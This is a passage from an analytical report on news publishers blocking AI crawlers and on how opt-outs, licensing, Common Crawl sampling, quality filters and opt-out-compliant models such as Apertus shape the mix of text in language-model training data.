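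The timing of some restrictions suggests that publishers also react to particular companies. In July 2024, a month after press reports that Perplexity's crawler was ignoring robots.txt, 26 reputable sites in Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' sample went from allowing the crawler partial access to barring it completely. Few misinformation sites did the same. In four of the six periods studied, the AI crawler that misinformation sites barred most often was PetalBot, which belongs to the Chinese company Huawei and gets little attention in the dispute over AI training.

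There is only weak evidence that partisan sites leave their text open to influence models, though some might. A site that hopes to shape chatbots' answers can have the same robots.txt, with no rule about AI, as a site whose owner has never heard of GPTBot. Most of the misinformation sites left their files unchanged, and the quarter that blocked ClaudeBot were not trying to influence Claude, unless a hosting company had blocked the crawler without their knowledge. To establish intent, researchers would need to ask the owners or find sites that write text specifically for crawlers, though the effect on a corpus is the same either way.

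### What blocking costs in traffic

Publishers who block AI crawlers risk losing readers. Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, studied 30 newspaper sites, 24 of which blocked an AI crawler. They compared the change in traffic at each site after it first blocked a crawler with the change over the same weeks at sites that blocked one later or never. They ended the comparison in May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews, because those search summaries changed traffic to news sites generally.

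Within six weeks of blocking, weekly visits were about 7% lower than expected from the comparison. Two commercial estimates of total traffic showed similar results, although only one was statistically significant. A third source tracked browsing by a panel of American households, which excludes bot visits. It also showed a fall of about 7%, but the margin of error ranged from a fall of about 14% to a rise of about 2%, so the evidence that human readers stayed away is suggestive at best.

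The effect also seems to be temporary and limited to the largest publishers. After about 20 weeks, the estimates were still negative but no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Zhao and Berman extended the analysis to 500 news sites and found a drop in traffic among the top 50 but none among those ranked 101 to 500, though traffic estimates for small sites are less reliable.

Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocked newspapers less, so fewer people thought to visit them. This is doubtful for training crawlers, because a new rule against GPTBot doesn't change what an existing model has already learned, and six weeks is too short for a developer to train and release a replacement. The explanation is more plausible for retrieval crawlers, but chatbots sent publishers few readers at the time. Large publishers are the most likely to block crawlers, even though they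 seem to lose the most from it. That makes sense if they expect licence fees or legal advantages to outweigh some lost visits.

Zhou and colleagues studied only retrieval and excluded training-only crawlers such as GPTBot. They followed 8,082 news outlets from January 2022 to December 2025 and estimated how many readers each AI service sent them. When an outlet blocked Perplexity's crawler, the number of readers Perplexity sent it fell by 46–48%. This is a percentage of the visits from one small service, so it can't be compared directly with Zhao and Berman's 7%, which is a percentage of all visits.

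The outlets that blocked retrieval resembled those that block training. Outlets with high factual ratings made up 85–97% of those blocking each service, compared with 54.5% of the sample. As blocking outlets withdrew, the pool still open to ChatGPT and Perplexity became less accurate on average and shifted politically to the right, with each outlet weighted by its 2022 search traffic.

The sources that Perplexity's users reached deteriorated less than this. Readers who would have gone to a blocked outlet went mainly to other large outlets that remained open, and to some extent to others of similar accuracy. A retrieval system chooses sources for each question, so it can replace one reliable newspaper with another. Training doesn't make this substitution automatically, so the developer has to notice the loss and correct for it. Zhou and colleagues' findings are therefore weak evidence of how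 blocking changes the views a model learns in training, even though the same kinds of outlet are involved.

### Licences that admit one developer

A publisher can block most AI developers but still supply text to one that pays. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, besides the Wall Street Journal and Le Monde, the New York Post, the Times of London, Bild and the Washington Post admitted OpenAI's crawlers in 2025 but barred others. Several of these papers lean conservative, so OpenAI may have lost less text from the mainstream right than a developer without licences. However, Press Gazette's January list had the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post blocking every crawler. FT Strategies found that the Journal admitted OpenAI's crawlers in July 2026, so either the paper changed its rules twice or the January list was wrong.

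Some licensed text never passes through a crawler, so a publisher's robots.txt file can block a company that already has its text. FT Strategies found that the Associated Press bars GPTBot despite its agreement with OpenAI, USA Today bars Meta's crawlers despite a reported deal with Meta, and the Spanish newspaper El País bars PerplexityBot although its owner is a partner of Perplexity. Blocking rates therefore probably overstate how much news text the largest developers lose, but they are a better guide to the loss for developers who rely on Common Crawl.

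A licence does not always permit training, either. In *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026), Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 such deals, says that training is becoming less common in them. Newer contracts tend to pay for the use of articles in answers. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Yahoo became the first company to take a collective licence whose payments depend on how an AI product uses each article and whether it credits the publisher. If this trend continues, licences will bring reliable journalism back into chatbots' answers but not into the text that models learn from.

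Publishers and AI companies are still signing deals. Anthropic paid a news publisher for the first time in November 2026, when it reached an agreement with the Associated Press. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) connects the deal with election night, which suggests that fresh election results mattered at least as much as an archive to train on. At the end of the month, Digiday reported a multi-year deal between Meta and Condé Nast, the publisher of Vogue and the New Yorker (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*).

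Small publishers have less bargaining power, which collective arrangements partly address. The coalition SPUR is trying to agree common standards for AI licences, and the New York Times was among many publishers that joined it (Tobitt, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*, 2026). Common terms would make it cheaper for a developer to license hundreds of local papers. If the licences cover training, that could restore more neutral news to training data than another contract with a famous publication would.

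### The New York Times case

The value of a training licence depends heavily on the outcome of a lawsuit that the New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Other publishers have brought similar claims, and together they assert rights in 10.8 million works. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that training on the articles is fair use. In early November 2026, both sides were waiting for the judge to decide that question by summary judgment, without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

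The American government has sided with the developers, telling the court that training on copyrighted text should not expose them to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). The publishers replied that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles (Law360, *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*). The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its own suit against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement (Tobitt, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, 2026).

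If the judge rules for OpenAI, publishers will have to rely more on technical barriers and contracts to make developers pay, and which outlets block crawlers will matter more for what models learn. A ruling for the publishers could make blocking matter less, because developers might need permission to train on any outlet's articles, including those of partisan sites that never blocked a crawler. The mix of news in a corpus would then depend on which outlets agreed to license their text.

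## Common Crawl and the corpora built from it

Common Crawl is a web archive that many AI developers rely on. A non-profit of the same name, founded by the entrepreneur Gil Elbaz, produces the archive and adds a new crawl roughly every month. Between 6 and 19 November 2026, its crawler, CCBot, collected 2.2 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains, according to *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026). About a third of the page addresses were new to the archive.

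A site that blocks CCBot withholds its new pages from every developer who relies on Common Crawl. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack (2024) examined 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that 64% were trained on filtered Common Crawl text.

### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl holds a small sample of the web. Common Crawl (2025) estimated that there were more than a trillion pages it could visit, so the November crawl covered about 0.2% of them. It finds new addresses through links on pages it has already crawled and through sitemaps, the lists of pages that sites publish for crawlers. In *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, Nagel (2022) explained that Common Crawl drops addresses it has not seen for 13 months and limits how many it keeps for each domain.

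That limit depends on how well connected the domain is. Nagel, a Common Crawl engineer, gave more detail in a reply to Stegrell (2023), in *Mixture of questions*: a domain's harmonic centrality determines how many of its pages the crawler samples. The harmonic centrality of a domain *x* is

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x), summed over every other domain y

where d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. If 100 domains link directly to a newspaper and another 1,000 reach it in two steps, they add 100 + 500 = 600 to its score.

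Common Crawl therefore takes more pages from a national newspaper than from an obscure blog, though usually far fewer than the newspaper has published. The archive loses more text if the newspaper blocks CCBot than if the blog does, but a simple count of blocking sites doesn't reflect this difference.

The mix of sites also changes between crawls for reasons unrelated to blocking. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026), by researchers at Common Crawl, models the domains Common Crawl covered from 2020 to 2025 as a persistent core surrounded by a changing shell. Two crawls can therefore differ partly because they happened to include different sites from the shell.

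### Four corpora from one archive

Four of the best-known corpora filtered from Common Crawl are free to download.

| Corpus | Builder | Crawls used | Main filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Google | April 2019 | Kept only lines ending in punctuation, and dropped any page with a word from a list of obscene terms |
| RefinedWeb | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | 2008 to February 2023 | Rules on length and repetition, a list of banned sites, strict removal of duplicates |
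| Dolma | Allen Institute for AI | May 2020 to June 2023 | Similar rules, plus classifiers that detect toxic text |
| FineWeb | Hugging Face | 2013 onwards | Rules chosen by training small models on the filtered text and comparing their test scores |

Google trained its T5 models on C4, and the Abu Dhabi institute trained its Falcon models largely on RefinedWeb. Dolma also includes books, code and the Reddit posts described earlier, but Common Crawl supplied about 81% of its tokens.

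The choice of crawls and filters strongly affects whose writing a corpus contains. Longpre and colleagues had people label thousands of websites by type and estimated how much of each corpus came from each type.

| Type of site | C4 | RefinedWeb | Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and periodicals | 11.5% | 16.8% | 22.9% |
| Social media and forums | 5.1% | 5.4% | 14.9% |
| Blogs | 23.2% | 16.3% | 20.1% |
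| Organisations and personal sites | 48.5% | 57.3% | 46.3% |

The columns do not add up to 100% because the table omits some types and a site can belong to more than one. The margins of error are wide, about 11 percentage points either way for news in Dolma. The estimated share of news in Dolma is still twice that in C4, even though both corpora predate most of the blocking.

### The first large audit of restrictions

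Longpre and colleagues carried out the first large audit of the sites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They took the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens to each corpus, 3,950 in total after removing duplicates, and added 10,000 chosen at random from the 10.1 million domains that appear in all three. They used the Internet Archive's old copies of these sites to trace how each robots.txt changed between January 2016 and April 2024.

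A token counted as restricted if its site completely barred at least one crawler belonging to an AI developer, Common Crawl or the Internet Archive. By April 2024, 5–7% of all tokens were restricted. Among tokens from the largest domains, the restricted share rose in a year from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, depending on the corpus.

These figures overstate the effect on Common Crawl. Of the tokens from C4's largest domains, 25.9% came from sites that barred OpenAI's crawlers, but only 13.3% came from sites that barred Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. A newspaper that barred only GPTBot counted as restricted, even though CCBot could still copy it.

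The audit's estimate that terms of service restrict 45% of C4 is much less precise than the robots.txt figures. A more detailed breakdown in the same paper gives 43.2%, plus or minus 15.2 points.

Longpre and colleagues forecast that robots.txt would restrict another 2–4% of all tokens by April 2025, but they have not published a repeat of the audit to check this. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 9.5% of the million most visited sites barred CCBot in late summer 2025. This is the closest later figure, but it is not directly comparable with the audit's figures, which are shares of tokens rather than sites.

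Anyone who repeats the audit with newer corpora will undercount opt-outs, because sites that block CCBot drop out of the domain lists researchers build from Common Crawl. Lawenda measured this in Slovakia, where the national registry publishes every domain name. In a random sample from the registry, 4.30% of working sites opted out of AI training, compared with 2.94% of the sampled sites that also appeared in Common Crawl. A study based on Common Crawl would have missed about a third of the opt-outs.

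### Did the text change?

Researchers can use FineWeb to check whether the text itself changed, because Hugging Face filtered each crawl separately and recorded where every page came from. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared FineWeb's text from a 2020 crawl and a 2025 crawl, each more than 170 billion tokens. The share of text from hyperpartisan domains, defined by which party's voters shared them on Twitter, rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. The share from outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) rates high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%.

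Using MBFC's ratings, they also report that the share for hyperpartisan right-wing outlets rose from 19.3% to 24.8%, and the share for hyperpartisan left-wing outlets rose from 18.9% to 22.4%.

These percentages cannot all be shares of the same total, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not state the denominators. The 27.7% for hyperpartisan sites is almost certainly a share of the text from the 15,200 domains with a Twitter-based score, because those sites are only some of the scored domains and could hardly supply that much of a corpus drawn from millions of domains. The 0.46% must be a share of all FineWeb tokens, because more than half of the outlets MBFC rates get a high factual rating.

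On this reading, the changes are small relative to the whole corpus. If scored domains supplied a tenth of FineWeb, hyperpartisan text would have risen from about 2.8% to 3.1% of all tokens. The loss of highly factual reporting is over 40% for those outlets, but only 0.2% of all tokens.

The paper's discussion section reports much larger changes than its results section. Comparing the periods before and after 2023, it reports that the share of text from hyperpartisan domains grew by 54.6% on the left and 43.5% on the right, while the share from balanced domains fell by 11.3%. The results section gives a combined rise of 12.1% for hyperpartisan domains between 2020 and 2025.

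If every scored domain counts as either hyperpartisan or balanced, the larger figures imply that hyperpartisan domains supplied about 17–21% of the scored text before 2023, well below the 27.7% in the 2020 crawl. Either that crawl was unusual or the two sections measured different things. The change goes in the same direction in both sections, but its size is uncertain.

It is also unclear how much of the change blocking caused. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti present the rise from 27.7% to 31.0% "without inferring causation". Their comparison starts more than three years before OpenAI announced GPTBot, so some of the change may have happened before most sites blocked anything. Partisan sites may also have published more, or attracted more links, which would have raised their page quota in Common Crawl.

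The label "hyperpartisan" also covers more than political commentary. The same study sampled five million sentences from each group of domains in a 2025 crawl and looked for words that occurred together unusually often. On the left, these pairs included "climate" and "change", but also "student" and "Yale", and "grants" and "NIH", the main American funder of medical research. On the right, they included "Jesus" and "God" as well as "Donald" and "Trump". Some of this text evidently comes from universities and religious organisations whose pages appeal mainly to one party's voters.

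Left-wing and right-wing sites also use different words when writing about the same groups of people. "Immigrant" tended to occur with "detention" and "Republicans" on left-wing sites, and with "illegal" and "Trump" on right-wing ones. Training on more text from one side exposes a model to more of that side's word associations, but the study did not test whether this changes the model's answers.

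### How the change compares with blocking rates

Blocking rates give a rough prediction of how much each share should have changed. The predictions below use the same calculation as the worked example for news outlets. They start from the 2020 shares and assume that FineWeb lost all text from the sites that barred GPTBot.

| Text | 2020 crawl | Predicted from blocking | 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
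| Hyperpartisan, by Twitter sharing | 27.7% | 30.4% | 31.0% |
| Hyperpartisan right, by MBFC | 19.3% | 31.0% | 24.8% |
| Hyperpartisan left, by MBFC | 18.9% | 25.5% | 22.4% |
| High factual reporting, by MBFC | 0.46% | 0.23% | 0.26% |

The Twitter-based measure changed about as much as predicted, and the share of highly factual reporting fell nearly as much as predicted. The two MBFC-based measures of partisanship rose only about half as much as predicted. Those two predictions are probably too high because they treat all other rated outlets, 58.0% of which barred GPTBot, as neutral.

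There are other reasons to expect a smaller change in FineWeb than the blocking rates suggest. Slightly fewer sites bar CCBot than GPTBot. Common Crawl also limits how many pages it takes from each domain, so it loses only that many when a newspaper with a huge archive withdraws. And filters may discard much of a site's text anyway, in which case blocking makes less difference to the finished corpus.

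Blocking has even less effect on a developer who trains on many years of crawls. Only four of the 96 crawls in FineWeb's 2024 release took place after OpenAI announced GPTBot. If all the crawls were the same size, and those four had the 2025 share of hyperpartisan text while the other 92 had the 2020 share, hyperpartisan text would make up 27.8% of the corpus, almost the same as in 2020. The change would be larger for developers who favour recent text.

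Articles also survive on other sites. Newspapers reprint agency reports, and smaller sites copy or paraphrase other people's stories. PPC Land quotes Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, dismissing the importance of any single publication for this reason: "Whatever you're saying, other people are saying too, on other sites." This is often true of the day's main events but much less so of a local investigation or a columnist's argument. Because FineWeb records a copied article under the address of the site that copied it, the fall in a newspaper's share may overstate how much of its reporting was lost, though how much survives this way is unknown.

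### Measured quality did not fall

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether FineWeb's average quality has fallen, as might be expected if blocking mainly removes the best text. They scored 10,000 snippets from every FineWeb crawl since 2015 with the model that Hugging Face had used to build FineWeb-Edu. Text that scored high enough for FineWeb-Edu made up 8.3% of tokens on average before 2022 and 9.7% since.

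This is good evidence against a general decline in explanatory text, but we can infer little about news from it, because the score measures how useful a text would be for teaching. A clear but false account of a scientific dispute could score higher than an accurate report of a council meeting. AI-written explanations, which became common on the web after 2022, may also have raised the average.

Losing some text may not worry developers much. A report published by the RFC Editor, which publishes internet standards documents, describes a workshop on AI opt-outs where one AI vendor said that "there are plenty of tokens available" even if many sites refuse. The vendor may be right about the quantity, but a developer with enough text has less reason to notice that the mix of text has changed.

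### Quality filters also choose between writers

Filters remove far more text than robots.txt does. The filters and duplicate removal used for RefinedWeb discarded nearly 90% of the original documents. Even a modest bias in a filter can have a large effect. Keeping 12% of one group's text and 6% of another's doubles the ratio of the first group's text to the second's, the same effect as blocking half of the second group's text.

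C4's list of obscene words had a similar effect. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) used a statistical model to estimate each document's dialect of English. They found that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. The ratio of African American English to White-aligned English documents therefore fell by about 38%, close to the loss of highly factual reporting in FineWeb.

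Filters trained to recognize good writing also favor some sources over others. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the kind of filter used for GPT-3 and applied it to articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not correlate with the factual reliability of professional news sources, so a filter like this would not make up for the loss of text when reliable outlets withdraw.

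Filters are a weaker explanation for the changes within FineWeb, since Hugging Face applied the same rules to both crawls. They matter more in comparisons of models trained on different corpora. If a model trained on Dolma answers political questions differently from one trained on C4, the cause may be the builders' choices, which doubled the share of news before most sites had blocked crawlers.

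Developers can also compensate for blocking by reweighting the text that remains. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest basing the weights on a record of which kinds of sites refuse crawlers.

### Paywalled articles in the archive

The amount of news in Common Crawl became a subject of public dispute on 4 November 2025, when The Atlantic published an investigation by Alex Reisner. According to PPC Land, Reisner found that the archive contained millions of articles from subscription publications, including the New York Times, the Economist and the Wall Street Journal.

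Common Crawl contains paywalled articles because many news sites enforce their paywalls in the reader's browser. The site sends the full article, and code in the browser then checks for a subscription and hides the text if there isn't one. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, never runs that code, so it saves the whole article.

Skrenta (2025), in *Setting the Record Straight*, replied the same day that CCBot does not log in to sites, go behind paywalls or use any method designed to evade restrictions. The two accounts are compatible because CCBot copies what the publisher's server sends to any visitor, and this still produces an archive full of articles that readers normally have to pay for. Publishers can prevent this by checking for a subscription before sending the text, or by naming CCBot in robots.txt, though neither step removes copies already in the archive.

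The dispute over those older copies is more serious. The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove them in July 2023, and the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents Danish publishers, made the same request a year later. In December 2024 Common Crawl's lawyer told the Alliance that about half of its members' content was gone. Reisner still found large quantities of both groups' articles, and no sign that Common Crawl had changed any content file since 2016. Yet the search tool on Common Crawl's website showed "no captures" for the New York Times in every crawl from 2013 to 2022. The tool gave similarly false results for more than 1,000 other domains in some crawls, and at least one publisher had relied on it to conclude that its articles were gone.

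Skrenta denied lying to publishers. He said Common Crawl cannot edit its archive files without breaking their integrity, so it leaves the affected pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public tools and indexes. That supports Reisner's main finding, because hiding a page from the index may stop someone from looking it up, but a developer who downloads the files in bulk still gets the article.

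In September 2025, Common Crawl published a registry of every legal opt-out request it had received. It said it wanted to alert people who use its data, many of whom did not know about the requests. Those users decide for themselves whether to exclude the text the requests cover.

Publishers increased the pressure on 29 April 2026, when the News/Media Alliance, a trade association, wrote on behalf of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). In its own account, *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, the association demands that Common Crawl delete content when publishers ask and ban the use of its archive for AI.

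In June another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that the trade body's lawyers were considering whether Common Crawl's statements about removals amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation. In the letter, Digital Content Next also rejected the idea behind the registry, arguing that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime". Skrenta declined to comment on the letter. In its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), Common Crawl said that it was still refining the registry and helping to develop technical standards for sites to state how others may use their content.

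Removing old articles could change training data more than blocking has so far. By June 2026 the registry listed the BBC, the Guardian, the Financial Times and Reuters, and a single entry from the News/Media Alliance covered more than 900 other news sites. A developer who excluded them all from every crawl would lose their old articles as well as their new ones. Deleting the articles from Common Crawl would affect existing corpora less, because C4 and FineWeb are separate copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.

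## Training with and without the sites that opted out

Researchers can measure the effect of opt-outs directly by training a model twice, once with text from the sites that opted out and once without it. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) did this with small models in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, and the models scored about equally well on tests of general knowledge either way. The researchers did not test the models' opinions. Larger models have been built under similar rules, but nobody has published unfiltered versions to compare them with.

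### Removing the blocked sites

Fan and colleagues started with FineWeb-Edu, the part of the FineWeb corpus that scores well for educational quality. They checked each site's robots.txt as of January 2025 and removed every document from sites that barred any of 11 named AI crawlers, including GPTBot and CCBot, or barred all crawlers. If a newspaper first barred GPTBot in 2023, the filter also removed its articles from 2015. In total, the filter removed 8% of the tokens.

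This was probably stricter than most developers are, since they can keep text they collected before a site closed and ignore rules that name only other companies' crawlers. But later in 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti counted many more closed pages in FineWeb-Edu, so the same experiment would probably remove much more text today.

Fan and colleagues used a classifier to sort both corpora by topic and format. The two were very similar, but the filtered one had a smaller share of news articles and of science and technology pages, and a larger share of personal blogs. Little else changed, partly because most small sites stayed in the corpus and cover many of the same subjects as the sites that were removed. In Longpre and colleagues' audit, which Lawenda cites, 26.5% of the 2,000 domains with the most tokens had restrictive robots.txt rules, compared with 3.4% of a random sample.

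The shift from news to blogs could still affect a model's views. A reporter and a blogger may give the same facts about a strike, but the blogger is freer to take a side.

### The data compliance gap

Fan and colleagues call the cost of obeying opt-outs the data compliance gap. It is the difference in test scores between two models that differ only in whether their training text went through the filter:

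gap = score without the filter − score with the filter

The researchers first measured the effect of the opt-outs by training models from scratch. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and was trained on 100 billion tokens. In the filtered model's training data, other pages replaced the missing ones, so the comparison shows the effect of changing the mix of text, not reducing the amount. For a third model, the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers from the filtered corpus, which cut about another 4% of its tokens.

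| Training text | Average of ten benchmarks | MMLU (school and university subjects) | WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.5 | 32.0 | 52.2 |
| Blocked sites removed | 42.8 | 32.0 | 57.5 |
| Blocked sites and news publishers removed | 42.6 | 31.8 | 55.2 |

The gap in the average is −0.3 points, so the filtered model did slightly better. Its lead comes entirely from WinoGrande, where random guessing would score 50%. On the other nine benchmarks, the unfiltered model averaged 41.4 and the filtered one 41.1. On one of those nine, a commonsense test with five options per question, both scored about 20%, no better than guessing. With only one model per corpus, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

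The filtered model showed clearer losses on Pinocchio, a benchmark that divides factual questions into six kinds. It did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on claims that people had deliberately altered to mislead a language model. Fan and colleagues think the first loss arose because medical and scientific sites, which often block crawlers, publish many tables. They suggest that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims, which would explain the second.

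The altered claims test whether a model accepts a falsehood, not how confident it is when the evidence is disputed. Pinocchio also includes political claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact has rated. Removing all 1,158 news publishers did not lower the model's score on these claims.

The second way of measuring the gap takes less computation because only the final stage of training is repeated. Fan and colleagues started with a partly trained filtered model and ran the final stage several times, each time adding back a different group of blocked sites. They did this for a model trained on 100 billion tokens in total and for one trained on 1.7 trillion.

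Only the medical sites made a consistent difference, mainly in the longer training run. Adding back nine of them, including WebMD and BioMed Central, raised the model's score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0 and its score on Pinocchio's health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding blocked news or science sites instead changed these scores by at most 1.1 points.

Adding back ten news sites, including the BBC and the New York Times, brought no consistent gain on questions about current events. But according to the paper, those sites held only about 1 billion tokens, compared with 4.5 trillion in the filtered corpus. If sampled in proportion, they would supply about 0.02% of the text in the final stage, so this test could hardly have detected an effect of news. The medical sites held about ten times as much text as the news sites.

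### How articles get round an opt-out

An article can stay in a corpus after its publisher opts out if other sites have copied it. To see how often this happens, Fan and colleagues searched both corpora for documents that shared 50 consecutive tokens with pages from three sites that had opted out.

| Site that opted out | Matching documents, unfiltered corpus | Matching documents, filtered corpus | Change |
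|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.354% | 0.267% | −25% |
| Medical Xpress | 0.702% | 0.637% | −9% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.539% | 0.348% | −35% |

The filter removed the New York Times's own pages, but documents that matched the paper were still three-quarters as common as before. Many of the remaining matches were republished articles. One personal site had copied a report on Google's quantum computing laboratory, and the entertainment site Unilad had quoted at length from a billionaire's essay on conservation.

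The matches for the other two sites mostly had different causes. Medical Xpress republishes material such as university press releases and agency reports, so the same text often exists elsewhere even if no one copies Medical Xpress. For Stack Exchange, the search found sources that users had quoted, such as a poem by Edgar Allan Poe. An opt-out therefore seems to work better for a forum's own answers than for news, which other sites have more reason to copy.

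The test counts a document that quotes one paragraph the same as a complete copy, so it doesn't show how much of the New York Times survives. The articles that survive are also unlikely to be typical. Other sites copy a famous person's essay more often than a report on a city budget, and they may add their own comments.

Fan and colleagues also tested the models with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about New York Times articles. The unfiltered model got 28.9% right and the filtered one 27.5%, while guessing would get about 25%. The researchers interpret this difference as a loss of specific knowledge, but with 1,000 questions, chance alone can move a score by more than a percentage point. Adding blocked news sites to the model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens did not improve its score, which was 30.2% before and 30.1% after.

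Large models did far better on the same questions. GPT-4o got 89.8% right without seeing the articles, and DeepSeek-R1, which had generated the questions, got 91.7%. Results from a model that barely beats guessing can't show how far a large model's accuracy would fall if its developer removed the newspaper from the training data.

The filter reduced copying. When the researchers gave each model the opening of a New York Times article to continue, the longest stretch it reproduced word for word was on average 8% shorter for the model trained on filtered data.

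### Equal scores and different views

These experiments are fairly good evidence that a small model loses little general knowledge when its developer excludes sites that opted out. They provide almost no evidence about the opinions expressed in its answers, because the benchmarks consist of questions with right answers. Two models could answer factual questions about rent control equally well, yet one might support the policy in seven answers out of ten and the other in four, and none of the benchmarks would detect the difference.

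FineWeb-Edu is also a poor corpus for finding such a difference, because selecting for educational quality probably removed much of the web's commentary and argument from both versions. Removing the same sites from the full FineWeb corpus would be a better test.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that models this small learn few facts and produce noisy scores, and that larger models memorise text more readily. A larger model might therefore learn more from a newspaper's columns and change more when trained without them.

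A filter that barely changes the mix of topics and formats is unlikely to change a model's opinions much on subjects that thousands of sites discuss. This is less certain for a dispute that only a few outlets cover in depth, because most of the serious reporting on it could disappear without changing the overall mix, much as FineWeb's large loss of highly factual reporting barely changed the corpus as a whole.

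### Apertus, a full-scale model that honours opt-outs

Several of the same researchers applied this filter to the training data for a much larger model, Apertus, which ETH Zurich and EPFL built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The versions released in September 2025 have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens.

In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tried to collect the robots.txt files, as of January 2025, of the million English-language domains and the million domains in other languages that supply the most text to FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart. They removed a site's text from every crawl since 2013 if its file barred AI crawlers, and kept the text if they couldn't get the file. This removed about 8% of English tokens and 4% of tokens in other languages. They also used only permissively licensed code and removed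 the 5% of documents that a classifier rated most toxic in each of nine languages.

The choice of languages probably had more effect than the opt-outs on whose writing Apertus learned from. About 40% of its pretraining text is not in English, and the corpus covers 1,811 languages.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the finished assistants with other models on factual accuracy and cultural knowledge. The factual test, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. The cultural tests cover local knowledge and everyday life in many countries.

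| Model | TruthfulQA | Cultural knowledge, average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 61.2 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 66.1 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 69.7 | 66.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B (Allen Institute for AI) | 73.2 | 58.1 |
| Apertus 8B | 56.7 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 55.1 | 58.2 |

Apertus 8B is about level with Meta's model of the same size, while Apertus 70B trails Meta's and Alibaba's models. The missing sites might contribute to that gap, but the models also differ in their other training text and their post-training. Apertus 70B improved on the 8B version by less than is usual in other model families, which suggests that something besides the filter limited its performance. The cultural tests measure knowledge about a country, so a high score doesn't mean that the model represents the range of opinion there.

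Republished text also weakened another of Apertus's safeguards. To stop the models from reciting copyrighted text, the builders didn't train them to predict certain tokens, which they chose based on the 50 tokens before each one. If two copies of a passage have different line breaks, the method skips different tokens in each, and a model can learn the whole passage from the two together. The builders tested 10,672 passages from old books. The 22 that the models reproduced most closely all came from works found on many sites, such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible.

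A second version followed in July 2026. For *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) continued training the first models on 2 to 4 trillion more tokens, now including images and audio, under the same opt-out rule. They report that the new 8B model leads fully open models of its class on cultural benchmarks.

Outsiders can check much of this because the training datasets are public. The documentation is less complete on crawling. *Apertus v1.5* (2026), AIAL's assessment of the model's public training-data summary, gave the summary 54% for transparency and noted that it declares the use of crawlers but gives no details about them.

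### What shapes Apertus's opinions

If Apertus answers political questions differently from other models, the opt-out filter may not be the reason, because its builders also trained the first version in how to answer questions on controversial subjects. They wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 principles, which draws on Swiss values such as neutrality and consensus-building. They collected 72,698 prompts that people answer differently depending on their ideology, and had Alibaba's Qwen3 model grade possible answers from 1 to 9 by how well they followed the charter. They then trained Apertus to favor the higher-graded answers.

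In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, an average of 97% of those with a view on a given principle agreed with it. This is strong support for the principles but little evidence of how people would settle particular disputes, since people who agree that a chatbot should be fair may disagree about what is fair.

Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models also generated many of the example answers. Neither company has published its full training data, so these answers could have exposed Apertus to views from sites its builders excluded.

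Ibrahim (2025), in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, reported that Apertus reproduces biases already present in large commercial systems. This suggests that honouring opt-outs doesn't remove those biases, but only a comparison with a version also trained on the opted-out sites could show whether honouring them strengthens or weakens the biases.

### Models trained only on openly licensed text

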